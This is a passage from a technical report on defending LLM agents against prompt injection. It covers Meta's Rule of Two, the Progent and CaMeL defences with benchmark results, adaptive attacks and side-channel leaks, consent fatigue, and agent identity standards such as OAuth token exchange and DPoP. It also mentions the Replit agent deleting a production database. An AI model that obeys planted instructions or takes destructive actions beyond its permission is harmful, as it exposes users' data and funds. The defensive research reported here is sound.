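A reviewer can save time by classifying each tool by what it could contribute to an attack. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Checking 20 tools for each capability takes 60 yes-or-no questions, whereas checking every pair of tools takes 380 judgments. The question about external communication is the easiest to get wrong. The EchoLeak attack on Microsoft's Copilot, disclosed in June 2025, combined all three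 capabilities and sent data out through an image, although Copilot had no tool for sending anything.

Four months later, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the idea into a design rule. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
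- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

According to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*, an agent that needs all three properties should work under supervision, such as a person approving its actions. Property C is broader than Willison's third capability because it includes changing things, so the rule covers attackers who want to delete records as well as those who want to copy them.

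Meta's example is Email-Bot, an assistant that has all three properties: it reads new messages from all kinds of senders, searches the existing inbox and sends replies. Its developer could let it read only messages from trusted senders, stop it from searching the existing inbox, or require the user to press "send", but each restriction would remove something people wanted the bot to do.

The rule is easy to apply but protects against less than it seems to. An accompanying diagram, reproduced in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), labels every overlap of two properties "Safe", which is too strong. An agent with A and C but no private data can still post an attacker's message in the company's name. The Replit agent needed only B and C to delete a production database, with no attacker present. Meta intends the rule for the worst consequences of prompt injection, and it doesn't cover an agent's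 own mistakes. The rule also applies to only one session at a time, but if an agent saves notes from an untrusted web page and reads them the next day, the later session has property A too.

The invoice agent needs all three properties, as do many agents that companies want to buy. Progent and CaMeL are attempts to let an agent keep them while limiting what an attacker can do. Both follow an approach set out in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) of building a system that stays secure even if its model is vulnerable.

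### Progent: rules for every call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks each of an agent's tool calls against a policy before the call runs. The policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids one tool when its arguments meet stated conditions. Progent checks the forbidding rules for that tool first and blocks the call if one applies. Otherwise, it allows the call only if another rule permits it. When a call is blocked, the agent receives an error message and can try something else. The check doesn't use a language model, so persuasive text can't influence it.

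Nobody can write such rules by hand for every task, so an LLM writes them. It drafts the first policy from the user's request before the agent has read anything from outside. The difficulty comes later, when the agent learns something that legitimately calls for more permissions. In the running example of Shi and colleagues, a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice:

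1. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's account on the chat service Slack. The LLM proposes adding tools for reading mail and posting to Slack.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the LLM narrows the posting rule to that one recipient.
4. One of the recent messages contains an attacker's instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address. If this fools the LLM, it proposes adding the tool for sending email.

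Steps 2 and 4 look alike because in both, text from an email leads to a request for more access. Progent checks only whether a proposed policy would expand the agent's permissions, not whether the request is good or bad. Let A(P) be the set of all calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if A(P′) ⊆ A(P), meaning that P already allowed every call that P′ allows. Any other change is an expansion. To decide which it is, Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that works out whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions, to look for a call that P′ allows and P does not. If no such call exists, the new policy takes effect automatically. Otherwise, someone has to approve it. Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement, meaning that the agent's permissions can only shrink between approvals.

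Progent was tested on AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark that has become the standard for prompt injection. It has 97 tasks in four simulated settings (banking, Slack, travel and office work). Each of its 629 security cases combines one of these tasks with an attacker's goal hidden in the data that tools return. Testers measure how often the attack succeeds and how often the agent completes the user's task.

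When GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, both ran the agent and generated the policies, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without a defence and 1.0% with Progent. The agent completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. On another benchmark, ASB, the success rate of attacks fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools.

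To simulate a careless user, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically in the test that produced the 1.0% rate. The guarantee about expansions therefore played no part in that result, which measures how well GPT-4o wrote the rules. An initial policy with no later updates reduced the rate to 2.5%. Manual review reduced it to zero, but this assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness who removed every inappropriate rule. On this benchmark, the rate with an ideal reviewer was only one percentage point lower than with automatic approval.

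*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) lists this reliance on well-written rules among Progent's limitations, along with the lack of any protection against attacks on an agent's text output. Writing policies by hand is error-prone, and an update that draws on an attacker's text may loosen them. The approval step can catch a loosened rule only if the approver notices the change.

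### CaMeL: a plan that outside text cannot change

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues presented CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", in 2025. It uses two models, an arrangement that Willison had proposed in 2023. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes the division: a privileged model plans the task from the user's request alone, and a quarantined model reads untrusted data but has no tools. For the invoice, CaMeL would work like this:

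1. The privileged model receives the clerk's request and writes a short program. It says to fetch the supplier's email, extract the invoice number and amount, look up the order and pay.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the email.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns the invoice number and amount. The interpreter stores them as variables, and the privileged model doesn't see the text.
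4. Before the payment, the interpreter runs a policy written in ordinary code, which returns "allow" or "deny".

An instruction in the email can't add a step, because the program is written before the email arrives, but it can still make the quarantined model return a false amount or account number. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL deals with this by labelling each value with its sources and who may read it, and giving the policy these labels along with the call. The accounts department could then refuse any payment whose account number came from an email. CaMeL calls the labels capabilities, but unlike Hardy's tickets, they describe data and don't by themselves grant access to anything.

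Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) report CaMeL's original results on AgentDojo in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. With OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and none of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output, which raises the cost of each task.

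Some information can still leak through side channels, two of which Debenedetti and colleagues demonstrated themselves. In one, the program's visible behaviour depends on a private value. For example, if a program fetches an outside web page once for every unpaid invoice, the page's owner can learn the number of invoices by counting the visits. In the other, an attacker triggers an error and infers private information from whether the program stops. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends replacing CaMeL's restricted form of Python with a purpose-built language that has only bounded loops and simple conditions, because Python's errors and flexible types make such leaks hard to rule out.

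*CaMeLoT* extends the design with temporal logic, a way of stating what must or must not happen over time, so that software can check a plan before running it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) adapts CaMeL to several agents working together, where an instruction planted in a database may reach one agent through another.

### What the 2026 tests found

AgentDojo favours systems that plan ahead. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, found that only 6 of its 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan in response to what it finds. All 60 tasks in their own benchmark require this. For instance, an online shop may ask the agent to log in first with a one-time code sent by email. The agent has to follow this instruction even though it comes from an outsider, in the text of the shop's page. The benchmark's tasks also average about 7 steps and 33 available tools, compared with 3.5 and 20 in AgentDojo.

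CaMeL completed none of these tasks with any of the four main models, because its program can't change once it is running. Progent completed between 3% and 25%. With so many tools, the LLM that writes Progent's rules made mistakes that built up over a long task, until Progent blocked almost everything useful. DRIFT, a 2025 system that also plans ahead but uses a model to judge departures from the plan, completed between 12% and 37%. Without a defence, three of the models completed between 52% and 60%, and the weakest completed 10%. Li and colleagues told the agents not to ask users for confirmation, so the results apply to unattended work.

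Their attacks were the standard ones from AgentDojo, which don't adapt to the defence. This matters because Narisetty and colleagues recount that an earlier group adapted its attacks to twelve published defences and broke most of them more than 90% of the time, though most had reportedly stopped almost all attacks before. Nearly all the broken defences tried to make the model recognise or resist malicious text, whereas Progent and CaMeL restrict actions.

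*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) automates adaptive attacks. A second LLM writes a malicious text, diagnoses what went wrong and writes another, for six rounds. It is given only each text's success rate and isn't told which defence is in use. The PIGuard filter stopped every standard attack on an agent using GPT-4o-mini, but 28% of adaptive attacks succeeded. Against DRIFT, the success rate rose from 2.6% for standard attacks to 6.4% for adaptive ones. Progent was about as effective against adaptive attacks as against standard ones, though 7.7% of adaptive attacks still succeeded. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models.

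Narisetty and colleagues attacked the LLM that updates Progent's policy, which is the system's weakest point. Their malicious text presented the attacker's action as a necessary step that the user had already authorised. The agent and the policy writer both used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without a defence, 4.2% with Progent, and 2.6% when the text was adapted to target Progent. They warn that the adapted attack may have been weak, since its polite wording also made the agent less likely to obey. Under attack, the agent completed 27% of tasks instead of 45%, and needed about 15 times as many model calls. Their company sells agent security based on the same approach, but they report these drawbacks plainly.

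The table brings the main results together. Figures are percentages, and each pair gives the undefended agent first.

| Defence and test | Agent's model | Successful attacks | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, Shi and colleagues | GPT-4o | 39.9 → 1.0 | About the same |
| Progent, Li and colleagues | GPT-4o | 37.8 → 1.7 | 53.3 → 6.7 |
| Progent, Li and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.6 → 1.6 | 51.7 → 25.0 |
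| Progent, Narisetty and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 25.8 → 4.2 | 45.2 → 27.1 |
| Progent, Ma and colleagues, adaptive attack | GPT-4o-mini | 52.4 → 7.7 | Down by at most 7 points |
| DRIFT, Li and colleagues | GPT-4o | 37.8 → 0.8 | 53.3 → 30.0 |
| DRIFT, Ma and colleagues, adaptive attack | GPT-4o-mini | 52.4 → 6.4 | Down by 18 points |
| CaMeL, Li and colleagues | GPT-4o | 37.8 → 0.0 | 53.3 → 0.0 |

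Progent reduced attacks in every test, but the useful work lost ranged from almost none to seven tasks in eight. This is probably because automatically written permissions depend on how well the LLM predicts what a task needs. GPT-4o could predict this well for AgentDojo's short tasks. A small model did worse on the same benchmark, and GPT-4o did worse with 33 tools and unexpected events during the task. A low attack rate can also be misleading, because it may only mean that the agent's permissions block most actions, including useful ones.

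Newer models resist the standard attack better. In tests by Ma and colleagues, it succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defence. Li and colleagues suspect that developers have trained recent models on that attack. But repeated attempts improve an attacker's chances. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding work, where an adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Agents that use better models still need limits outside the model, because anyone can send a hundred emails.

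How much a user's request leaves to outside text also affects how often attacks succeed. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks into three groups on this basis. Some requests give the action and all its details, such as changing an address to one the user types in. Others name the action but leave the details to a document, as in "pay this bill". The most open requests leave the action itself to a document, such as doing everything on a to-do list. Against an undefended agent using GPT-4o-mini, the standard attack succeeded in 43%, 64% and 88% of cases respectively. Filters did badly on the most open tasks because an attacker can write the malicious step as one more item on the list. Progent and DRIFT kept the success rate at or below 11% in all three groups, mostly by limiting the agent to read-only tools for the most open tasks.

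An organisation can consider the effect of strict limits on tools when it designs an agent's work. An agent that pays invoices by a fixed procedure can work under strict limits and lose little usefulness, but one that handles whatever arrives in a shared mailbox will either become much less useful or need frequent exceptions.

### Human approval and consent fatigue

A person usually decides on those exceptions. The six agencies want approval before any high-impact action, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. Requests to delete logs should wait in quarantine until someone has reviewed them. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. If the agent decided, text that persuaded it to make a payment could also persuade it that the payment didn't need approval.

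The same idea can be very simple for ordinary software. Spring AI Community's *Human-in-the-Loop Approval*, the documentation for a developer tool, recommends requiring approval for anything that "writes, deletes, sends, or spends" and none for local tools that only read. If the program calling a protected tool can't show the user a confirmation request, the call fails.

Agents can ask for approval so often that users start granting it out of habit. NIST calls this consent fatigue and compares it to a known trick in which attackers who have a stolen password send login prompts to the victim's phone until the victim approves one. With agents, the habit can form without an attacker. NIST also warns about elicitation, an MCP feature for asking the user for more information during a task. Elicitation can help an agent do what the user wants, but it could also be used to ask for a password. The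 MCP specification warns against using it to request sensitive information.

One remedy is to ask for approval less often. Suppose an agent handles 100 invoices a day and makes three tool calls for each, one of them a payment. Approving every call means 300 prompts a day, and approving only payments means 100. If payments that match an order and stay under a set amount go through automatically, and nine in ten qualify, ten are left, which is few enough for someone to read. Progent reduces the number differently, by requiring approval only for policy updates that expand the agent's permissions. These made up 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo, but the share would probably be higher for tasks that change course more often.

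NIST mentions another remedy, the "flight plan", in which the user approves a whole sequence of actions in advance. This replaces many small decisions with one that people may consider properly. It has the same weakness as CaMeL's fixed program, because an agent that meets something unexpected must either stop or ask again. A plan may also leave out an important detail. The clerk can approve "pay the supplier's invoice" before the agent opens the email, but can't approve the account number until afterwards. For payments, it makes sense to ask the user again at the end, showing the amount, the recipient and where each came from.

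Software can also make the routine decisions. Willison reported in 2026 that Anthropic had made auto mode, which spares users most permission prompts, the default in its coding agent Claude Code for several types of subscription. This should reduce fatigue, but it replaces the user's judgement with a model's. The six agencies would require approval from several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and from a person as well when the stakes are high.

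### Misuse within the permitted limits

A reader commenting on NIST's post objected that permissions control what an agent can access but not what it does with that access. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the related point that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions there are authorised. The strength of the objection depends on how specific the permissions are.

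The objection is right if the permission is simply "may make payments", because an attacker who controls the agent can then pay anyone. A rule that allows payments only to approved suppliers removes most of that opportunity. The attacker could still make the agent overpay a supplier, unless another rule requires the amount to match the order. A rule on the data's origin can also require the amount to come from the order database. Each added rule lets software block more kinds of misuse.

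The rules should limit totals as well as individual actions. With a cap of £5,000 per payment, an agent that can make 100 payments a day could still lose £500,000 in a day, so a daily cap is needed too. The same applies to the bulk extraction of client records described earlier.

Permission rules can't prevent misuse that stays within what the user allowed. For example, a user might ask an agent to book a good hotel in Paris, and an attacker's text could steer it towards one of several suitable hotels. Shi and colleagues say that Progent can't stop such attacks, and they excluded two such cases from their AgentDojo tests. They argued that whoever controls the hotel listings could falsify them, which would deceive a human too. That is a fair reason to leave the cases out of a test of permissions, but a company whose agent chooses suppliers is still exposed to such attacks.

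Progent and CaMeL are also not designed to prevent a planted document from making an agent's summary misleading, because writing a summary involves no forbidden tool call. A manager who relies on that summary could pay the wrong supplier even though every permission worked as intended. An organisation therefore has to check the agent's summaries and recommendations, for example by comparing them with a second source before anyone acts on them.

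## October 2025 to October 2026: giving each agent its own identity and credentials

A rule that lets the invoice agent pay approved suppliers up to £5,000 works only if the bank can tell the agent's calls from everyone else's. Often it can't, because the agent has logged in as an employee. According to the OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026), the most pressing security threat from agents is that people widely share their own passwords, API keys, tokens and session cookies with them. The foundation maintains login standards, so it has a stake in the alternatives it recommends, but NIST made the same complaint in August.

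### Three ways to log in

An agent can use a person's login, act on a person's behalf under its own identity, or act as itself. Suppose it pays the paper supplier £1,840. The bank's log and the permissions that apply depend on the arrangement:

| Arrangement | Entry in the audit log | Permissions that apply |
|---|---|---|
| The agent uses the clerk's login | The clerk paid £1,840 | The clerk's |
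| The agent acts on the clerk's behalf | The invoice agent paid £1,840 for the clerk | Only those that both the clerk and the agent have |
| The agent acts as itself | The invoice agent paid £1,840 | The agent's |

When an agent shares a clerk's login, an investigator can't tell from the log whether a payment came from the clerk, the agent or an attacker steering the agent. Members of the OpenID Foundation's group on AI identity report that private equity firms have assistants that sign in to email and document systems as partners of the firm to research possible acquisitions. They also report that some insurers have agents that decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. The members give no counts to show how common this is, but regulators in both industries expect to know who made a decision.

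Letting an agent share a person's account also weakens rate limits and systems that look for unusual behaviour, because they assume that each credential belongs to one actor with fairly steady habits. A clerk might open forty invoices a day, while an agent on the same account makes thousands of calls an hour. Either the alarm goes off constantly, or somebody raises its threshold and it no longer catches a thief who has stolen the clerk's password.

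NIST is concerned about non-repudiation, the ability to prove who made a transaction so that they can't later deny it. If an agent acts under a clerk's identity, a clerk who made a fraudulent payment could blame the agent, and a clerk whose agent made the payment could not prove that the agent did it. Agents on a person's own computer act under that person's identity by default, because a program normally runs with the rights of whoever started it. NIST recommends running these agents in a hardened harness, or in a container that limits which files they can access and which commands they can run.

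Acting under its own identity suits an agent that runs without anyone's request, such as one that searches for overdue invoices every night. The log is then accurate and complete. But if people can also send that agent requests, the log doesn't show who made them, and those people may gain access they aren't entitled to. For example, a temp who isn't allowed to see the directors' expenses could ask for them through an agent whose own account can read them. This is the confused deputy problem again, with an ordinary employee in place of the attacker.

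When a person makes a request, the agent should therefore act on that person's behalf under its own identity. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) requires each agent to have its own baseline permissions, separate from those of anyone it acts for, and requires credentials and logs to show who delegated what. This approach also reconciles OWASP's advice to run tools in the user's context with its advice to give each agent its own identity.

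Identifying agents is harder for consumer services. A company can decide how its own agents log in, but an online shop has no control over the agent a customer uses. If the customer has given the agent a password, the shop may not be able to tell the agent from the customer. NIST says that FIDO, the industry body behind passkeys, is working on authenticators for agents that are tied to a user's identity, but that this work is still at an early stage. NIST expects people to keep sharing passwords until the secure method is also easy.

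### The standards effort

The OpenID Foundation's group published a white paper on agent identity on 7 October 2025 as a call to action. NIST's concept paper followed in February 2026, with a comment period from 5 February to 2 April. In it, Booth and colleagues proposed a project to show how existing identity standards could work for agents, with five focus areas:

- **Identification:** letting access systems distinguish agents from people, whether the agent needs approval for each step or works alone.
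- **Authorisation:** granting rights through OAuth and enforcing them with policies.
- **Access delegation:** linking agents to particular users so that somebody remains accountable.
- **Logging and transparency:** linking each action to the agent's identity and making the results visible.
- **Data flows:** recording where prompts and other inputs came from, so that policies can take their origin into account.

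Identity standards do little for the last of these. A token can show that the invoice agent sent a payment request, but not that the account number in it came from an outsider's email. Tracing the number to its source requires something like the labels that CaMeL attaches to each value.

Booth and colleagues left out standalone LLMs, systems that only retrieve documents, and external agents from untrusted sources, though a later phase may include the external agents. Starting with agents that a company controls is reasonable, but the invoice agent may soon be corresponding with a supplier's agent. For this case, the Coalition for Secure AI briefly advises checking a signed, time-limited credential on every request and starting with cautious permissions such as read-only access.

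Much of the concept paper consists of questions, such as whether the data describing an agent's identity should be fixed or change with the task. The coalition, whose contributors include staff from IBM, Google, Amazon and Meta, answered many of them on 20 March with a set of requirements. It wants companies to extend their existing identity systems instead of building separate ones for agents, and to match controls to risk. An agent that looks up public answers needs registration, basic logging and a narrow, short-lived account. One that handles money or personal data needs everything described below, plus human approval for critical actions.

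In a post on 27 August, NIST similarly argued that most of the necessary standards already exist but that companies are too rushed to use them. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens. The August post had promised a sequel on the principles of durable agent design, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series on 27 October.

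The project has moved slowly. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, was still soliciting comments in November, according to the project's page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" is the centre's new abbreviation for "Super Intelligence"). It had published a summary of earlier comments but not its planned practice guide, which is to include working examples built from commercial products. For now, companies have to combine the existing standards themselves.

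### Proving which software is running

Before a company issues a credential to the invoice agent, it has to verify that the program asking for one is the invoice agent. The traditional method is to put a secret in the program's configuration file, but anyone who can read the file can pose as the agent.

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard that avoids the starting secret. The platform that runs the program vouches for it instead. With SPIRE, software that implements the standard, the process goes roughly like this:

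1. An administrator registers a description of the agent, for example that it runs from a certain software image, under a certain system account, on the finance department's machines. The administrator also gives it a name made up of the company's domain and the agent's role.
2. A helper program on each machine proves to a central server which machine it is on. It might use a document signed by the cloud provider.
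3. When the invoice agent starts, it asks the helper for an identity and presents no secret. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling and compares the answer with the registered descriptions.
4. If they match, the agent receives a certificate with its name, and a private key to go with it. The certificate soon expires, and SPIRE replaces it before then.

The agent can now prove its identity to other services by signing with the key, without a password stored in a file that someone could steal. However, the certificate proves only that the process matches its description, so it stays the same after the agent reads a malicious email. The OpenID Foundation's group adds that two agents built on one model can behave very differently if their instructions differ, and no standard credential records that difference.

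An attacker might also replace only the agent's model, and the altered agent would keep its credentials. Where the stakes are high, the coalition therefore wants a signed manifest that lists the code's version and its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the file. A check at start-up confirms that the code matches the manifest. In the strictest version, a secure enclave, which is an isolated part of the processor, creates the agent's key and produces signed evidence of which program is inside it. These checks don't cover a model that the company rents from a provider and calls over the internet, so the company has to trust the provider's statement of which version answered.

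It is also unclear how many identities the invoice agent should have when a hundred copies of it are running. Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that this question came up at the November meeting of the IETF, which sets internet standards. OAuth has never made clear whether a client identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running instance of it. If all the copies share an identifier, nobody can tell from the log which one made a bad payment, but separate identifiers can't be listed in a rule beforehand.

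The coalition wants each running instance to have its own identity, derived from a record of the agent's code, configuration and policy. The bank could then write its rules for the invoice-agent role and record the specific instance in its log. But the coalition lets "crews" of cooperating agents share one service account, even though its adoption plan begins with eliminating shared accounts. A company that wants to trace payments should probably avoid using this exception.

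### Naming both the clerk and the agent

The SPIFFE certificate identifies the agent but contains nothing about the clerk. OAuth token exchange, a 2020 extension of the OAuth standard, can produce a token that names both:

1. The clerk signs in, and the company's authorisation server issues a token that names the clerk.
2. The agent sends the server that token along with proof of its own identity, and asks for a new token to use at the payment service.
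3. The server verifies both, checks that this agent may act for this clerk, and decides how much access to grant.
4. It issues a token with the clerk in a field called "sub", for subject, and the agent in a field called "act", for actor.

The payment service can then copy both names into its log. The standard also permits impersonation, where the new token names only the clerk. Impersonation is safer than sharing a password, because the token can grant limited access and expire quickly, but it leaves the same misleading log entry. A buyer whose vendor advertises token exchange should therefore ask to see the actor field in a real token. The coalition prefers delegation with both names for anything beyond simple, tool-like operations.

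A log with both names shows that the clerk signed in and that the server accepted the agent as the clerk's delegate, but not that the clerk wanted this payment. If the supplier's email persuades the agent to pay a different supplier, the agent can use the clerk's delegation to do it, and the log will record the payment as made for the clerk. A reader who commented on NIST's August post described a similar gap. Permission is given at one moment, and the agent may then switch tools or find another route to its goal, so each authorisation can be valid even though the work as a whole no longer matches the original request. The token therefore has to include information about the task as well.

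### Limiting where a token works and what it allows

A token can specify its audience, the service that should accept it. Suppose the agent uses one token for the document store, the order database and the bank. An attacker who takes over the document store can steal the token when the agent next fetches an invoice and use it at the bank. If the agent has a separate token for each service, the bank rejects the stolen one because its audience is the document store.

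This protection fails if services pass tokens along. An MCP server often has to call another system to carry out an agent's request, and the easiest way is to forward the token it received. The coalition forbids this. Its gateways check the incoming token and send a new, narrower one made for the next system.

A token's scope lists what the token permits. Traditional scopes are short labels, such as "view invoices" or "make payments", that don't specify which invoice or how much money. To address this, NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, a more recent OAuth extension that puts a structured description of the operation in the token. For a payment, the description could include the amount, currency and recipient. Both sides must agree on these fields in advance so that the bank's software can process them. Doing this for each kind of action takes a fair amount of work, which is sensible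 for payments but hard to justify for reading documents.

### What the agent can do for this clerk on this task

Once a token describes the user, the agent and the task, a service can work out the effective permission. Let U be the set of actions the user may take, A the set the agent may take, and T the set the task requires. The agent should be able to take only the actions in all three sets:

E = U ∩ A ∩ T

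Suppose the clerk works in the stationery department's accounts and can pay up to £10,000. The agent serves every department and can pay up to £5,000. The task is to pay one £1,840 invoice from the paper supplier.

| Action | Clerk | Agent | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the paper supplier's invoice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Read another department's invoices | No | Yes | No | Refused |
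| Pay the paper supplier | Up to £10,000 | Up to £5,000 | Up to £1,840 | Up to £1,840 |
| Pay another approved supplier | Up to £10,000 | Up to £5,000 | No | Refused |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Yes | No | No | Refused |

Each of the three sets of limits blocks something the other two would allow. Without the clerk's limits, a clerk with a broader task could use the agent to read other departments' invoices. Without the agent's limits, a manipulated agent could change bank details whenever the task was loosely worded. Without the task's limits, the agent could pay any approved supplier up to £5,000.

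A program can also combine permissions incorrectly. The invoice agent holds both its own credentials and the clerk's delegated token. If a service accepts a request that either one permits, instead of requiring both to permit it, the clerk and the agent each gain the other's permissions. The coalition tells services to enforce both sets of limits at every step. A tester can check this by having a user with few permissions request something that only the agent may do.

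The coalition's sample rule for its own invoice agent allows a payment if the actor is the invoice agent, the user is an accounts-payable analyst, the amount is no more than 5,000, the supplier is on the approved list, and a risk score is below 70. These conditions cover U and A but not T. If an email tricked the agent into paying 4,900 to the wrong approved supplier, the payment would meet all five conditions unless its risk score was 70 or higher. The coalition mentions elsewhere that tokens can carry the details of one transaction, and a rule for payments ought to require such tokens.

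The authorisation server should take those details from the order database and the supplier register, or show them to the clerk first. If the agent supplied them from the email, the task limit would allow the fraud.

### Tying a token to a key

All these limits reduce what a thief can do with a stolen bearer token, but the thief can still use it. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), an OAuth extension from 2023, makes a copied token useless by itself:

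1. The agent creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key and sends the public one to the authorisation server when it asks for a token.
2. The server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token.
3. For each call, the agent uses the private key to sign a fresh proof. This covers the type of request, the address it goes to, the time and a fingerprint of the token.
4. The payment service checks the signature, confirms that the key matches the fingerprint in the token, and rejects old proofs. It can also reject any it has seen before.

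Someone who finds the token in a log file can't produce the proof. NIST says DPoP can mitigate many cases of token theft. But it doesn't help if the private key is in a file beside the token, because the thief will copy both. The OpenID Foundation's group wants agents to keep their secrets in protected hardware, which can sign with a key without revealing it. Most laptops and phones now have such hardware.

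DPoP doesn't protect against an attacker who steers the agent by prompt injection, because the agent will sign whatever calls it makes. The proof also doesn't cover the contents of the request, including the payment amount. DPoP only checks that the sender is the program that obtained the token, so the limits on audience, scope and task have to restrict what that program requests.

### A 90-day key and a 10-minute token

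Suppose the company gives its agent an API key and replaces it every 90 days. The key lasts 12,960 times as long as a 10-minute token. If a theft is equally likely at any moment, a stolen key works for another 45 days on average and a stolen token for another five minutes.

The ratio overstates the gain in safety. The OpenID Foundation's group notes that agents may make thousands of calls an hour. At 3,000 an hour, a thief with suitable software can make 500 calls in ten minutes, enough to empty an account that has no payment limits. A short lifetime helps most when the theft is discovered late or the thief works slowly, as with a key left in a public code repository for weeks. It doesn't help if the attacker controls the agent, because the agent will keep collecting new tokens until somebody stops the server from issuing them.

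A token's lifetime matters for honest use too. Many services check a token's signature without contacting the server that issued it. This is fast, but if an administrator withdraws a permission, these services can keep accepting it until the token expires. The token is a stored decision of the kind Saltzer and Schroeder warned about, and a 10-minute lifetime means it can be out of date for at most ten minutes.

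Published advice disagrees on how long tokens should last, so a company can comply with one checklist and fail another. The OpenID Foundation's group wants tokens for most agent operations to expire within minutes, "not hours or days", and urges NIST to set explicit maximums. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests seconds to minutes for delegation tokens. The draft of OWASP's entry on identity abuse used five minutes in its example, while the example in the OAuth standard, from 2012, is an hour. In its August post, NIST asks for short-lived credentials but gives no number. For old, low-risk systems, the coalition still accepts API keys if staff replace them often, but it doesn't specify how often.

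Practice lags behind all of them. Members of the OpenID Foundation's group have seen agents in production using tokens that last four months and are kept in a secure vault. The vault protects the token in storage but not after the agent takes it out.

Engineers have reasons to choose long token lifetimes. If tokens last 10 minutes, an eight-hour job needs 48, and if the authorisation server goes down, every agent in the company stops within ten minutes. Identity teams also told the group that they get days rather than months to connect a new agent, and an API key takes minutes to set up. A sensible compromise would be to base the lifetime on what the token permits, such as a few minutes for a payment and perhaps an hour for reading purchase orders.

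Some long-lived keys are outside the company's control. In March 2026, direct access to most LLMs, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic, still required an API key. An agent with excellent credentials for the bank could therefore still need a permanent key for its own model. Companies can keep that key in a gateway that adds it to each request, so the agent never holds it, but they then have to run and protect another system.

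### Chains of agents

These mechanisms work well for one clerk, one agent and one bank. The OpenID Foundation's group describes a longer chain, in which a person's request goes to a personal agent, which passes part of it to a specialised agent, which calls an agent at an outside company. The last service may receive only the information that some agent is making a request, with nothing about the person who started it or the agents in between.

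If each agent hands its token to the next, they all inherit the first agent's rights, which is the problem OWASP described. Each copy also makes the token easier to steal. Token exchange is better because each agent can request a narrower token for the next. The coalition wants scope to shrink at every hand-over and never exceed what the delegating party is allowed to do. Companies should also limit the length of the chain, and revoking a delegation should cancel all those that depend on it. In the earlier formula, each further agent adds another set to the intersection, so the permission can't grow.

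Narrowing permissions is difficult in practice because an orchestrating agent has to know what a sub-agent will need before the sub-agent starts. If it grants too little, the task fails halfway, and engineers will be tempted to pass on all of its permissions. Sub-agents that agents create themselves are also difficult to handle because nobody has registered them and they may exist for only a few seconds.

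The record of the chain also has limited use in access decisions. Token exchange lets a token list earlier actors inside the actor field, one nested within another. Under the standard, services are to base access decisions only on the user and the current actor, and to treat the earlier actors as information. An investigator can read the list afterwards, but a bank that follows the standard can't refuse a payment because an agent it distrusts handled the request two steps earlier.

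*Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) proposes a separate signed token for each transaction. When the clerk's request enters the company's systems, a dedicated service issues a token that records the user, the software that made the request and the details of what it authorises. Each internal service passes this token on with its own calls. In the invoice example, the fraud check and the payment service would both receive a token for paying the paper supplier £1,840 at the clerk's request.

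Transaction tokens limit the damage when an attacker takes over one of those services. Normally, the fraud check has a standing account, and the payment service accepts any request from it. If the payment service also requires a transaction token, an attacker who controls the fraud check can act only on the invoices that pass through it, and only within the terms recorded for each.

The design works within a trust domain, roughly one company's own systems. The bank and the supplier's agent are outside it, so the agent has to go back to ordinary OAuth tokens when dealing with them. The design was still a draft in late 2026. Version 11, by Tulshibagwale and colleagues, appeared on 30 July. The IETF's OAuth working group had agreed to the document and planned to submit it for approval in December.

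*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) adapts the idea to agents without a new kind of token. Each hand-over replaces the token but keeps the user in the subject field and the original agent in the actor field. This preserves the beginning of the chain, which is the part that services most often lose. The proposal is an individual draft, which anyone may submit, and was due to expire on 23 November 2026 unless renewed.

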